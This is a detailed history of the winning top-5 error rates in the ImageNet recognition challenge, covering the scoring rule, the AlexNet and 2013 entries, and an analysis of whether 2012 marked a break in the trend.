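# The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet challenge, 2012 to 2017: the shape of the curve and the time it took to cross the human range

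## The contest, the measure and the eight winning scores

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly computer vision contest that ran from 2010 to 2017. Research teams wrote programs to name the objects in photographs, and in the original task each photograph belonged to one of 1,000 categories. The organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the correct category was not among a program's five guesses. The year's lowest official error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 2.25 percent in 2017, passing the 5.1 percent that one trained person had scored on the same task.

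### The photographs and their labels

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and the contest used only a small part of it. Its builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, in which a whippet is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. For each category they sent queries to several image search engines, in English and in translation. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that the object was in the picture. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' account of the first five contests, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain that an image of a Burmese cat might need five votes, while an image in the general category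 "cat" needs far fewer. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories.

Fei-Fei Li (2010), in *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, invited researchers to try their algorithms on ImageNet images, with image search and automatic annotation as the eventual uses. ILSVRC began with 1,000 categories and 1,461,406 images, compared with 20 categories and 19,737 images that year in PASCAL VOC, the most similar existing contest. The organisers chose categories so that none contained another, so a program shown a whippet could not choose a general "dog" category. Later contests added other tasks with separate scores, such as drawing a box around the object.

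From 2012 the training set held 1,281,167 labelled images, between 732 and 1,300 for each category. The validation set held 50,000 images with public labels, which teams used to check their own work. The test set held 100,000 images whose labels the organisers withheld, so teams uploaded their guesses to a server for scoring. In 2010 the test set was larger, at 150,000 images, and the organisers later published its labels. The training images came from ImageNet. For validation and testing the organisers collected new photographs by the same method and split them at random, so the two sets should be about equally hard.

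Russakovsky's team checked the labels of 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong, or one in 300. This count excludes images whose label was right but that also deserved a second one. Those images were the reason for the contest's unusual scoring rule.

### Why five guesses

Each image has only one label, because labelling every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. The organisers give the example of a photograph labelled "strawberry" that also shows an apple. The answer "apple" correctly identifies an object in the picture but doesn't match the label, and a program cannot determine from the picture which fruit was labelled. The organisers therefore let each program return five categories and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label.

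In symbols, let $C_i$ be the label of image $i$ and $c_{i1}, \ldots, c_{i5}$ the five guesses. Let $d(c_{ij}, C_i)$ be 0 if guess $j$ matches the label and 1 if it does not. Over $N$ test images,

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i)$$

If a program's five guesses for the fruit picture are apple, strawberry, lemon, fig and orange, the values of $d$ are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The smallest is 0, so the image adds nothing to the error. If only the first guess counted, the program would score 1, a miss. On a test set of 100,000 images, each miss adds a thousandth of a percentage point, which is why the official scores run to five decimals. ImageNet (2012) lists a score of 0.16422 for that year's winner, which means it missed 16,422 photographs. In 2015, the two best teams' totals differed by 14 photographs.

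Besides allowing for unlabelled objects, the five-guess rule lets a program that cannot tell two terriers apart name both. From 2012 the categories included 120 breeds of dog. Berg, Li and Deng (2010) report in their slides on the first contest, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, that the best error was 47 percent with one guess and 28 percent with five. Some of that gap comes from unlabelled objects and some from hedging between lookalikes, but the scores do not show how much each contributes. Five guesses drawn at random would miss 99.5 percent of the time, and the simple baseline system of 2010 missed 80 percent.

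In the first two years the organisers also computed a hierarchical error, which penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. Berg and colleagues found the order of entries "almost the same" under flat and hierarchical scoring in 2010, and Russakovsky and colleagues later reported the same order under top-1, top-5 and hierarchical error. From 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

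### The two winners before neural networks

The first two winning teams relied on image features that people had designed by hand. In 2010 a joint team from NEC Labs America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers described small patches of each photograph using two standard methods, SIFT (which records the directions of edges) and local binary patterns (which record texture). The team recoded these descriptions into a form that suits simple classifiers and trained a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates one category from the others. The team's top-5 error was 28.2 percent, against 33.6 for the runner-up, and it took the top three places, according to the Beckman Institute (2010), where the Illinois members worked.

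That runner-up, the Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE), won in 2011 with 25.8 percent. Its system used Fisher vectors, which summarise how the patches of one image differ from a statistical model of patches in general. The vectors were so long that the team had to compress them before training one linear support vector machine per category.

### The eight scores

The table gives the winning error in each contest among systems trained only on the images the organisers provided. From 2012 on, every winner used convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small learned filters across the whole image, layer after layer.

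| Contest | Winning team | Top-5 error (%) | Results public | Entries, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (with Illinois and Rutgers) | 28.2 | 3 September 2010 | 35 |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 26 October 2011 | 15 |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.42 | 13 October 2012 | 29 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74 | 2013 | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.66 | by 2 September 2014 | 123 |
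| 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft Research) | 3.57 | late 2015 | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 26 September 2016 | 172 |
| 2017 | WMW (Momenta and University of Oxford) | 2.25 | 2017 | 115 |

The scores up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the 2015 score comes from the ImageNet results page. The 2017 score and all the entry counts come from the organisers' closing slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). Those slides round the 2016 error to 3 percent, but people usually quote 2.99 percent.

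The number of entries later grew partly because the contest added tasks. In 2010 classification was the only task, so all 35 entries competed in it. The 29 entries of 2012 included 16 for classification, 8 for localisation (the task with boxes) and 5 for a side contest on dog breeds. One team could also submit several entries, and the 123 entries of 2014 came from 36 teams.

The contests were not exactly a year apart. ImageNet (2010) posted full results on 3 September, ImageNet (2011) on 26 October and ImageNet (2012) on 13 October, five days after participants had received preliminary ones. The 2014 scores were public by 2 September, when the organisers announced the paper that analyses them. A November news item from the University of Adelaide, *Great Imagenet detection results* (2015), places that year's submission deadline a week earlier. ImageNet (2016) announced the next results on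 26 September. The 2015 entrants therefore had roughly fourteen months or more after the previous scores came out, and the 2016 entrants had eleven at most. A chart with one evenly spaced point per year makes the fall to 3.57 look a little steeper than it was, and the fall to 2.99 a little shallower.

Random variation in the choice of test images is too small to change the shape of the curve. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test set at random and recomputed each score. The resulting 99.9 percent intervals are far apart: 16.04 to 16.80 for the 2012 winner, 11.41 to 12.08 for 2013 and 6.40 to 6.92 for 2014.

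### Whether the test stayed the same

The ImageNet challenge changed some of its categories and images between 2010 and 2012. In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, including scenes such as "New Zealand beach" that could not sensibly be marked with a box. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. They also collected new validation and test images. Russakovsky and colleagues still treat the early scores as comparable because the contest kept 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, although using identical images would have made the comparison more reliable.

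Some evidence suggests that adding dog breeds made the task harder. Dogs were already among the hardest groups of categories in 2010, with an average error of 62 percent across all submissions. The 2012 results of two returning teams also fit this. XRCE, now working with the French institute INRIA, described a training method about 2 percent better than its previous one, but its official error rose from 25.8 to 27.1 percent. On the new validation images, the University of Amsterdam measured an error about 8 percent lower than its 2011 system's, but its official error fell by less than 5 percent, from 31.0 to 29.6. Two teams are not much evidence, and their systems may have differed in other ways. If the 2012 test was harder by a point or so, the drop from 25.8 to 16.42 slightly understates the real advance.

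The last six scores in the table, from 2012 to 2017, appear to be based on the same 100,000 photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues state that the dataset did not change between 2012 and 2014. ImageNet's rules for 2016 describe the classification data as "unchanged from ILSVRC 2012", which makes a different set in 2015 very unlikely. For 2017, Park and colleagues give a total of 1,431,167 images, exactly the sum of the 2012 training, validation and test sets.

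### Why published curves differ

Readers who look up this curve elsewhere will find other numbers, most of them correct answers to a slightly different question.

The most common source of confusion is training data. Some teams also entered systems trained on outside images, which helped in the early years. SuperVision's error in 2012 was 15.32 percent with outside images and 16.42 without them, and Clarifai's in 2013 was 11.20 with them and 11.74 without. A chart that mixes the two kinds of entry can show an improvement between those years of anywhere from 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points, while the improvement on provided data alone was 4.7. The organisers made this mistake themselves. Russakovsky and colleagues give SuperVision's 2012 localisation error as 33.5 percent in a passage restricted to provided data, but that is its score with outside data, and the correct figure is 34.2. The advantage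 later faded. In 2014 the best entry with outside data had an error of 11.36 percent, compared with 6.66 for GoogLeNet, which used none. In 2017 the team NUS-Qihoo_DPNs entered both ways, and the extra images reduced its error from 2.74 to 2.71 percent.

The score also depends on the image set. Because the validation labels are public, researchers can score themselves on those 50,000 images, and many papers report that number. It is usually close to the test score, but the gap varies. In 2015, Qualcomm Research had an error of 4.84 percent on validation and 4.87 percent on test, while FACEALL-BUPT, a team from Beijing, had 7.03 and 7.50. Some teams that year also tuned their systems on the validation images, so their validation scores no longer measured performance on unseen images.

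Nearly every winning entry was an ensemble, meaning the team averaged the predictions of several trained networks. Papers about a network design often report the error of a single network, which is normally higher. The gap varies by system. In the 2015 detection task, where a higher score is better, Microsoft's ensemble scored 62.1 and its best single model scored 58.8.

Once the errors are small, rounding noticeably affects the percentage falls from year to year. Park and colleagues print falls of 16.7 percent for 2016 and 23.3 percent for 2017, which follow from errors of 0.036, 0.03 and 0.023. The two-decimal scores in the table give falls of 16.2 and 24.7 percent.

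Many accounts leave years out. Textbooks tend to present the contest as a history of network designs. Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, covers it in a chapter called "Classic Architectures". The easiest years to drop from such a history are 2011, 2013 and 2016, since none of them is associated with a famous new design. Leaving them out changes the shape of the curve. Without 2011, neural networks seem to have cut the error by 11.8 points when they arrived, but 2.4 of those points came from better hand-designed features. Without 2013, the next step looks like a single fall of 9.8 points, but it took two contests with different winners, with falls of 4.7 and 5.1 points.

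## 2012: AlexNet and the largest fall in percentage points

In 2012 the winning error fell from 25.8 to 16.42 percent, a drop of 9.4 percentage points and the largest in any year of the contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won under the team name SuperVision, with a network now called AlexNet after Krizhevsky. It was the first deep neural network entered in the contest, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

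### From pixels to five guesses

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights, or parameters), adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The Toronto team set all the weights to random values and let the network learn image features through training, instead of designing them by hand, as earlier winners had.

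*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons. The team first shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, cut out the central square and subtracted the average training image. The network took a 224 by 224 pixel patch from that square, with three colour values per pixel, and processed it in eight learned layers.

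The first five layers are convolutional. In the first, 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels, slide across the patch four pixels at a time. A filter gives a high output wherever the picture resembles its pattern. After training, some of these filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour. The next four layers have 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, which respond to patterns in the previous layer's outputs. After layers one, two and five, a step called max-pooling shrinks the grid of outputs by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

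The last three layers are fully connected, meaning every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The first two have 4,096 neurons each, and the third has 1,000, one per category. A function called softmax turns those 1,000 outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The five most probable categories are the network's five guesses.

The parameters are spread very unevenly across the layers. The first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 × 96 = 34,848 weights. The first fully connected layer connects 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 input values to 4,096 neurons, so it has about 38 million weights. By the same arithmetic, the five convolutional layers together hold less than 4 percent of the total, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of them made the results worse. Removing a middle one lowered top-1 accuracy by about two points.

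### Training without memorising

The team trained the network on 128 labelled photographs at a time. After each batch, the backpropagation algorithm calculated how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and the program adjusted every weight slightly to reduce that error. The program made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million training images.

One choice made this much faster. Neural networks had commonly used the function tanh, which flattens out towards 1 or −1 when its input is large. Where the curve is flat, changing a weight hardly alters the output, so the algorithm gets almost no signal about which way to go. The Toronto team used rectified linear units instead:

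$$f(x) = \max(0, x)$$

This function returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so it never flattens on the positive side. In the team's test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, a four-layer network with rectified units reached 25 percent training error six times faster than the same network with tanh.

The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia GTX 580 graphics card, so the team split it across two. Each card held half of the filters, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. The third layer took input from both cards, for example, while each half of the fourth took input only from its own card. Training took five to six days. A network with half as many filters per convolutional layer, trained on one card, had a top-5 error 1.2 points higher.

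The larger problem was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones. The network had 60 million parameters to set, but the 1.2 million labels supplied only about 12 million bits of information, since choosing one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits. The team used two main remedies.

- **Data augmentation** means making altered copies of the training images. The program cut random 224-pixel patches out of each 256-pixel square and flipped some of them left to right, which multiplied the training set by 2,048 (though the copies were very similar to one another). It also varied the colour and intensity of the light, which reduced top-1 error by more than a point.
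- **Dropout** means switching off neurons at random. For each training example, the program set each neuron in the first two fully connected layers to zero with a probability of one half. A neuron therefore could not rely on any particular other neuron being present. At test time all the neurons were active and the program halved their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

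According to the paper, damping neurons whose neighbours were very active took 1.2 points off the top-5 error, and letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap took off 0.3. Averaging the predictions for ten patches of each test photograph, instead of using one, took off 1.3. With the 1.2 points from the second card, these add up to 4 points, less than half of the year's fall, though the sum is rough because the effects may overlap. Dropout and the random patches may have mattered more, but the paper gives no error rate for a network trained without them and reports only that it overfitted substantially.

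### Three scores from one design

Sources cite three different error rates for AlexNet in the 2012 contest, and all three are correct. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which a computing magazine reprinted in 2017, lists them all in its results section.

| Top-5 error (%) | What the team scored | Training images | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2 | One network | Provided data | Validation set |
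| 16.4 | Five similar networks, averaged | Provided data | Test set |
| 15.3 | The five, plus two networks pre-trained on a larger ImageNet release | Outside data | Test set |

The team trained networks on all of the larger release, which held 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then adjusted them on the contest's images. Because the test labels were hidden, the team could not score every network on the test set, but they reported that validation and test errors never differed by more than 0.1 percentage points in their experience.

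Averaging five networks lowered the error by 1.8 percentage points, and the outside images helped lower it by another 1.1. One pre-trained network alone had an error of 16.6%, almost as low as the five together. Some of that improvement may have come from the network's sixth convolutional layer rather than the extra images.

The runner-up was ISI, a team from the University of Tokyo, with 26.17 percent. The paper's abstract compares this with 15.3 percent, a gap of 10.9 points, but that figure comes from the Toronto entry that used outside data. The description of ISI's entry mentions no outside images, so the fairer comparison is with Toronto's 16.42 percent. That gap is 9.75 points, or 9,750 photographs out of 100,000. Understanding AI puts the network 10 points ahead of the 2011 winner, which also depends on the entry with outside data. ISI's entry was a weighted combination of several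 classifiers, and a single Toronto network would still have beaten it by about 8 points.

Sampling error does not explain the gap, since Russakovsky and colleagues give ISI's score a 99.9 percent interval of 25.71 to 26.65. The 120 dog breeds cannot explain it either, because a separate analysis by ImageNet found that SuperVision did better than ISI on nearly all of the categories.

Changes to the contest between 2010 and 2012 can't explain the fall either. Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran a single network on the 2010 test set, whose labels were public, and its top-5 error was 17.0 percent. The 2010 winner's error on the same images was 28.2 percent, and the best result published since then was 25.7. The team did most of its experiments on this version of the data, so some of its choices may have suited those images. But the advantage was just as large in 2012, when the labels were hidden.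 On a much larger task, with 10,184 categories, the network's top-5 error was 40.9 percent, compared with 60.9 for the best published method.

### AI Impacts' test for a break in the trend

A very large fall can still fit a steep trend, so AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in many technologies, compared AlexNet's result with the earlier trend. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* measures the discontinuity, which is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that AlexNet delivered beyond what the trend predicted. The
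 group found a jump of 3 years using the raw error, 4 using the logarithm of the error and 6 using its reciprocal (one divided by the error). All three are below the 10-year threshold it chose because bigger jumps seem to be rare. At the time of its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it had verified about five jumps above that threshold.

The calculation needs only three winning errors: 28.2 in 2010, 25.8 in 2011 and 16.4 in 2012. If $g$ is the chosen scale, the discontinuity $D$ is

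$$D = \frac{g(16.4) - g(25.8)}{g(25.8) - g(28.2)} - 1$$

The fraction divides the progress made in 2012 by the progress made the year before. Subtracting 1 removes the year of progress expected from the trend.

On the raw scale, the error fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and 9.4 points in 2012. The second fall is 3.9 times the first, or 3.9 years of progress at the 2011 rate. Subtracting the one year that passed gives a jump of 2.9 years. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances are equal proportional falls. The 2011 winner cut the error by 8.5 percent, and it would take 5.1 such cuts to get from 25.8 to 16.4, so the jump is 4.1 years. The reciprocal of the error rose from 0.0355 to 0.0388 in 2011 and then to 0.0610 in 2012. The second rise is 6.7 times the first, so the jump is 5.7 years.

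| Scale | One year at the earlier rate | Error predicted for 2012 (%) | Jump in years | AI Impacts' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | Error falls by 2.4 points | 23.4 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Logarithm | Error falls by 8.5 percent | 23.6 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Reciprocal | 1/error rises by 0.0033 | 23.8 | 5.7 | 6 |

The three scales predict almost the same error for 2012, but they imply different numbers of years to get from there to 16.4 percent. On the raw scale, the error falls by 2.4 points every year. On the logarithmic scale, the yearly fall shrinks as the error does, and is only about 1.5 points by the time the error reaches 16.4 percent. On the reciprocal scale, it is down to about 0.9 points. AI Impacts considers the logarithmic and reciprocal scales more plausible than the raw one because going from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than halving an error of 2 percent. This seems right, but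 it doesn't settle which of the two to use.

A more serious defect of the raw scale is that no result in 2012 could have reached the 10-year mark. Even a program that labelled every photograph correctly would have beaten the predicted error of 23.4 percent by only 23.4 points, or 9.75 years of progress, so falling short of the mark on this scale means nothing. On the other two scales, a program could have reached the mark with an error of about 9.7 percent for the logarithm and 13.3 percent for the reciprocal.

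### Two points are a weak trend

AI Impacts drew its trend through only two contests. The group acknowledges that the shape of the earlier curve is "entirely ambiguous" and says it treats the trend as a straight line for simplicity.

The answer is very sensitive to the 2011 score. If that year's winning error had been 26.8% instead of 25.8%, the jump on the reciprocal scale would have been 11.8 years, which is above the threshold. At 24.8%, it would have been 3.2 years. The change of categories that year could easily have shifted the score by one point. The dates also matter a little, because the 2011 results came out almost fourteen months after those of 2010, and the 2012 results less than twelve months after that. Allowing for this raises the three jumps to about 3.5, 4.9 and 6.7 years.

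The scores on the 2010 test set (28.2, 25.7 and 17.0) all refer to the same photographs, so changing categories don't affect them. Treating them as yearly results gives jumps of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.8 years, slightly smaller than before. But the 17.0 comes from a single network, and this trend is also based on two points.

Longer records do not always remove the ambiguity. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* includes the size of the Royal Navy's largest class of sailing warships from 1637 to 1876. Using a linear or exponential trend, the group found eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years in one measure of ship size and six in another. Using a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, it found no jumps of more than ten years in either measure.

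### What the other 2012 entries suggest

The other teams' results give another estimate of the 2012 winning error without AlexNet. The other 14 classification entries on ImageNet's results page had top-5 errors between 26.17 and 41.05 percent. Without the Toronto team, the winning error would have risen slightly, from 25.8 percent in 2011 to 26.17 percent, instead of falling to between 23.4 and 23.8 percent as the trend predicts.

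The leading rivals were also close together. ISI scored 26.17, Oxford's VGG team 26.98 and XRCE/INRIA 27.06, and all three fed Fisher vectors into linear classifiers, much as the 2011 winner had done. VGG's most elaborate system, which added object detectors, was only 0.3 points better than its baseline of 27.30. XRCE/INRIA gained over 6 points by using much longer vectors, but that only brought it level with the others. ISI's error had fallen by almost 10 points in a year, from 36.0, as large a drop as the one AlexNet caused, but ISI was catching up with methods that other teams already had.

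Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, recalls in her memoir (quoted by Understanding AI) that the first two contests brought "only incremental gains" and that she began to wonder whether the project had failed. She first reacted to the 2012 result with disbelief. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that most vision researchers had assumed that a network learning only from labelled examples would never solve the task.

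Using the runner-up's score as the trend changes the calculation a great deal. The error without neural networks fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, about one point a year. At that pace, the 9.8-point gap between ISI and AlexNet equals 9.8 years of progress on the raw scale, 12.7 on the logarithmic scale and 16.9 on the reciprocal scale. The logarithmic and reciprocal figures now exceed AI Impacts' threshold.

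These figures are probably too high, because the scores of two returning teams suggest that the 2012 test may have been harder than the previous one. If the new test added one point to every team's error, removing that point gives jumps of 6.5, 8.8 and 12.0 years, and only the reciprocal stays above the threshold. The one-point correction is a guess, and the conclusion depends on its size.

The case for a sharp break is stronger than AI Impacts' headline suggests. Its method assumes that hand-designed systems would have kept improving at the 2011 rate, but such entries from several experienced teams improved more slowly or not at all. The estimates of 3, 4 and 6 years therefore look more like low estimates than middling ones. AI Impacts does list the 6-year figure in its spreadsheet under notable discontinuities of less than ten years.

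The rival scores are a much poorer guide to what would have happened after 2012 without AlexNet, because most of its ingredients already existed. Yann LeCun had described a seven-layer network for reading documents in 1998, and according to Understanding AI, there were few design differences between his networks and AlexNet apart from a thousandfold increase in parameters, from 60,000 to 60 million. The 2012 paper cites earlier work on rectified units and a similar convolutional network by Dan Cireşan and colleagues. If the Toronto team had not entered, another group might well have entered a large convolutional network within a year or two, and the same fall would have appeared a little later on the curve.

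## 2013: Clarifai, ZFNet and refinements of the same design

In 2013 the winning error fell from 16.42 to 11.74 percent. The winner was Clarifai, Matthew Zeiler's company, with Zeiler as the only listed team member. ImageNet (2013) posted the results on 14 November, thirteen months after those of 2012. ZFNet, a network that Zeiler designed with Rob Fergus at New York University (NYU), was a separate entry with a higher error, though many accounts credit it with the win.

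### Clarifai, ZF and the ZFNet paper

ImageNet's official list, *Results of ILSVRC2013*, ranks Clarifai first and ZF, the team of Zeiler and Fergus, third, with a top-5 error of 13.51 percent. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the paper that describes ZFNet, reports 14.8 percent for an average of six networks. All the scores below are for the same 100,000 test photographs.

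| System | What the team scored | Training images | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai | Several networks, plus one trained on 5,000 categories | Outside data | 11.20 |
| Clarifai | Several networks, averaged | Provided data | 11.74 |
| Clarifai | One network | Provided data | 12.54 |
| ZF | Five networks of four designs, averaged | Provided data | 13.51 |
| ZFNet paper | Six networks, averaged | Provided data | 14.8 |
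| ZFNet paper | One network, larger version | Provided data | 16.1 |

The mistake is common in teaching material. IIT Kharagpur (2018) names ZF Net as the 2013 winner in its course slides, and Georgia Tech lists Zeiler and Fergus among the contest's winners. It's easy to make because Zeiler used the same visualisation technique to choose the networks for both entries. He also spoke at the contest's workshop in December, and ImageNet lists his talk under almost the same title as the ZFNet paper.

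The ZFNet paper itself shows that its 14.8 percent was not the winning error in 2013. A footnote acknowledges that the 2013 contest had already surpassed this result, and in the version published in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus call their model "some way short of the winner". Using 14.8 percent for 2013 would make the error seem to fall by 1.6 points that year and 8.1 the next, when it actually fell by 4.7 and 5.1.

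### Tracing a filter's output back to the picture

Zeiler and Fergus thought that without knowing why convolutional networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. The first layer was already easy to inspect, because its filters apply directly to pixels and can be printed as small pictures. Filters in later layers apply to the outputs of other filters, so their weights are hard to interpret by looking at them.

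Zeiler and Fergus therefore attached a second network, called a deconvolutional network or deconvnet, which runs the first network's layers in reverse. They describe the procedure as follows.

1. They ran a photograph through the trained network, chose one strong output of one filter and set every other output in that layer to zero.
2. They reversed the pooling. Max-pooling discards the positions of the values it keeps, so the program had recorded those positions on the way up. It now put each value back where it came from.
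3. They set negative values to zero, as the original network does.
4. They applied the layer's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally.

Repeating the last three steps layer by layer leads back to the pixels. The result looks like a small piece of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the chosen output stand out. The calculation is close to finding a gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman worked out that connection a month later in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

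For each filter, Zeiler and Fergus looked at the nine strongest responses among the validation images. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, and the third to text and textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had filters for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had filters for whole objects such as keyboards. One fifth-layer filter responded strongly to nine photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was detecting the grass in the background of each.

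This evidence depends heavily on who interprets it. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review, considers it a major limitation of such methods that researchers usually interpret the pictures by eye. Zeiler and Fergus ran one check that doesn't have this problem. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the network's outputs changed. When the square covered the region that appeared in a filter's reconstruction, that filter's output dropped sharply. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the network classify the image as "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concede in the 2014 version that the method still shows only one output at a time, not how the outputs of a layer work together.

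### Two faults in AlexNet's early layers

The pictures of AlexNet showed two problems. The first-layer filters responded mostly to very fine detail or very broad patches, and some hardly responded to anything. The second layer contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart.

AlexNet's first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. By the standard rule for sampling, a stride of $s$ pixels can capture only patterns that repeat at intervals longer than $2s$ pixels, or 8 pixels here. Finer patterns show up as coarser ones. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, sampled every 4, produce the same readings as stripes that repeat every 20, so the later layers cannot distinguish them.

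Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and cut the stride from 4 to 2. The shorter stride lowers the limit for capturing repeating patterns correctly from 8 pixels per repeat to 4, so stripes that repeat every 5 pixels come through correctly. The smaller filters need only 7 × 7 × 3 × 96 = 14,112 weights, compared with 34,848 in AlexNet, but the network applies them at about four times as many positions. The new filters were more varied, fewer were inactive, and pictures of the second layer no longer showed the false patterns.

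Aliasing remained a weakness of convolutional networks. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang later pointed out that common downsampling methods still ignored the sampling theorem, and raised ImageNet accuracy by blurring slightly before each downsampling step.

To measure the gain, Zeiler and Fergus first rebuilt AlexNet and got a top-5 error of 18.1 percent on the validation set, close to the 18.2 in the AlexNet paper. Their redesigned network scored 16.5, an improvement of 1.6 points over the rebuilt one. They report 1.7 because they count from the published figure. The 1.6-point gain is the best available figure for the effect of the new first layers, but it probably overstates that effect a little because the redesign also changed the middle layers. The new network ran on one graphics card, so it restored connections that the Toronto team had left out when splitting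 AlexNet across two. The paper has no experiment that separates the two changes.

Averaging several networks reduced the gain. Five of the new networks together had an error of 15.3 percent on the test set, 1.1 points lower than five AlexNets. The Toronto team had needed seven networks and images from outside the challenge to reach the same score.

The paper also tested which parts of AlexNet mattered. Removing two middle convolutional layers raised the error from 18.1 to 22.1 percent, and removing the two large fully connected layers raised it to 22.4. Removing all four raised it to 50.1, far more than the two separate increases combined. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the number of layers mattered more than any single layer.

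### The rest of the field

Of the 18 teams on ImageNet's 2013 classification list, 16 used convolutional networks for at least part of their system, up from one team the year before. Nine of the 18 beat AlexNet's 16.42 percent error. The National University of Singapore (NUS) finished behind Clarifai with 12.95 percent, followed by ZF with 13.51; Andrew Howard, a consultant working alone, with 13.55; and OverFeat, another NYU team that included Fergus, with 14.18. Howard and ZF were 44 photographs apart, a difference well within chance.

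Shared software helped the other teams catch up so quickly. Krizhevsky had released his code, and Howard and the Chinese team Trimps-Soushen started from it. NUS thanked him for it in its entry. But the code did not guarantee a good result. Trimps-Soushen, which went on to win in 2016, used a smaller network and had an error of 26.20 percent, no better than the best hand-designed system of 2012. A team from Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities tried networks with up to about 120 million parameters, twice as many as AlexNet, and its lowest error was 21.67 percent. The University of Amsterdam's team ran an entry entirely on an iPhone 5s, at two photographs a second, and had an error of 16.59 percent, almost level with the previous year's winner.

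Howard's entry is the clearest example of a simple idea producing a large gain. In *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification*, Howard (2013) explains that AlexNet's square crop threw away roughly 30 percent of each photograph's pixels, which could include a cat's ears or tail. He took training patches from the whole photograph and varied its contrast, brightness and colour at random. At test time he took three overlapping square views of the photograph at each of three sizes, then used AlexNet's five patches and their mirror images from each view. He averaged the resulting 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 90 predictions.

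These changes cut the validation error of a single network from 18.2 to 15.9 percent. About 0.8 points of the improvement came from the new training images and 1.5 from the additional predictions. Most of the 90 predictions were redundant, and a simple search found 15 that did just as well. Howard's total gain of 2.3 points was larger than ZFNet's, and he achieved it without changing the network's design.

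Other teams measured smaller refinements, some of them on the validation set and some on the official test set.

| Refinement | Team | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra image transformations | Howard | 18.2 | 15.9 | Validation set |
| Adding a hand-designed system to one network | VGG (Oxford) | 17.70 | 15.25 | Test set |
| Smaller filters and shorter stride | Zeiler and Fergus | 18.1 | 16.5 | Validation set |
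| Predicting at six image sizes instead of one | OverFeat | 16.97 | 16.27 | Validation set |
| Correcting outputs by comparison with similar labelled images | NUS | 13.99 | 13.30 | Test set |

The OverFeat figures come from the team's 2013 paper, *OverFeat*, and describe one of its faster networks. NUS reached its final 12.95% error by also retraining on the validation images.

VGG's hand-designed system had an error of 23.08 percent by itself, more than 5 points worse than its neural network, but combining the two lowered the network's error by 2.5 points, presumably because they made different mistakes. NUS also used hand-designed features in its second-place entry, so the older methods still had some value in 2013.

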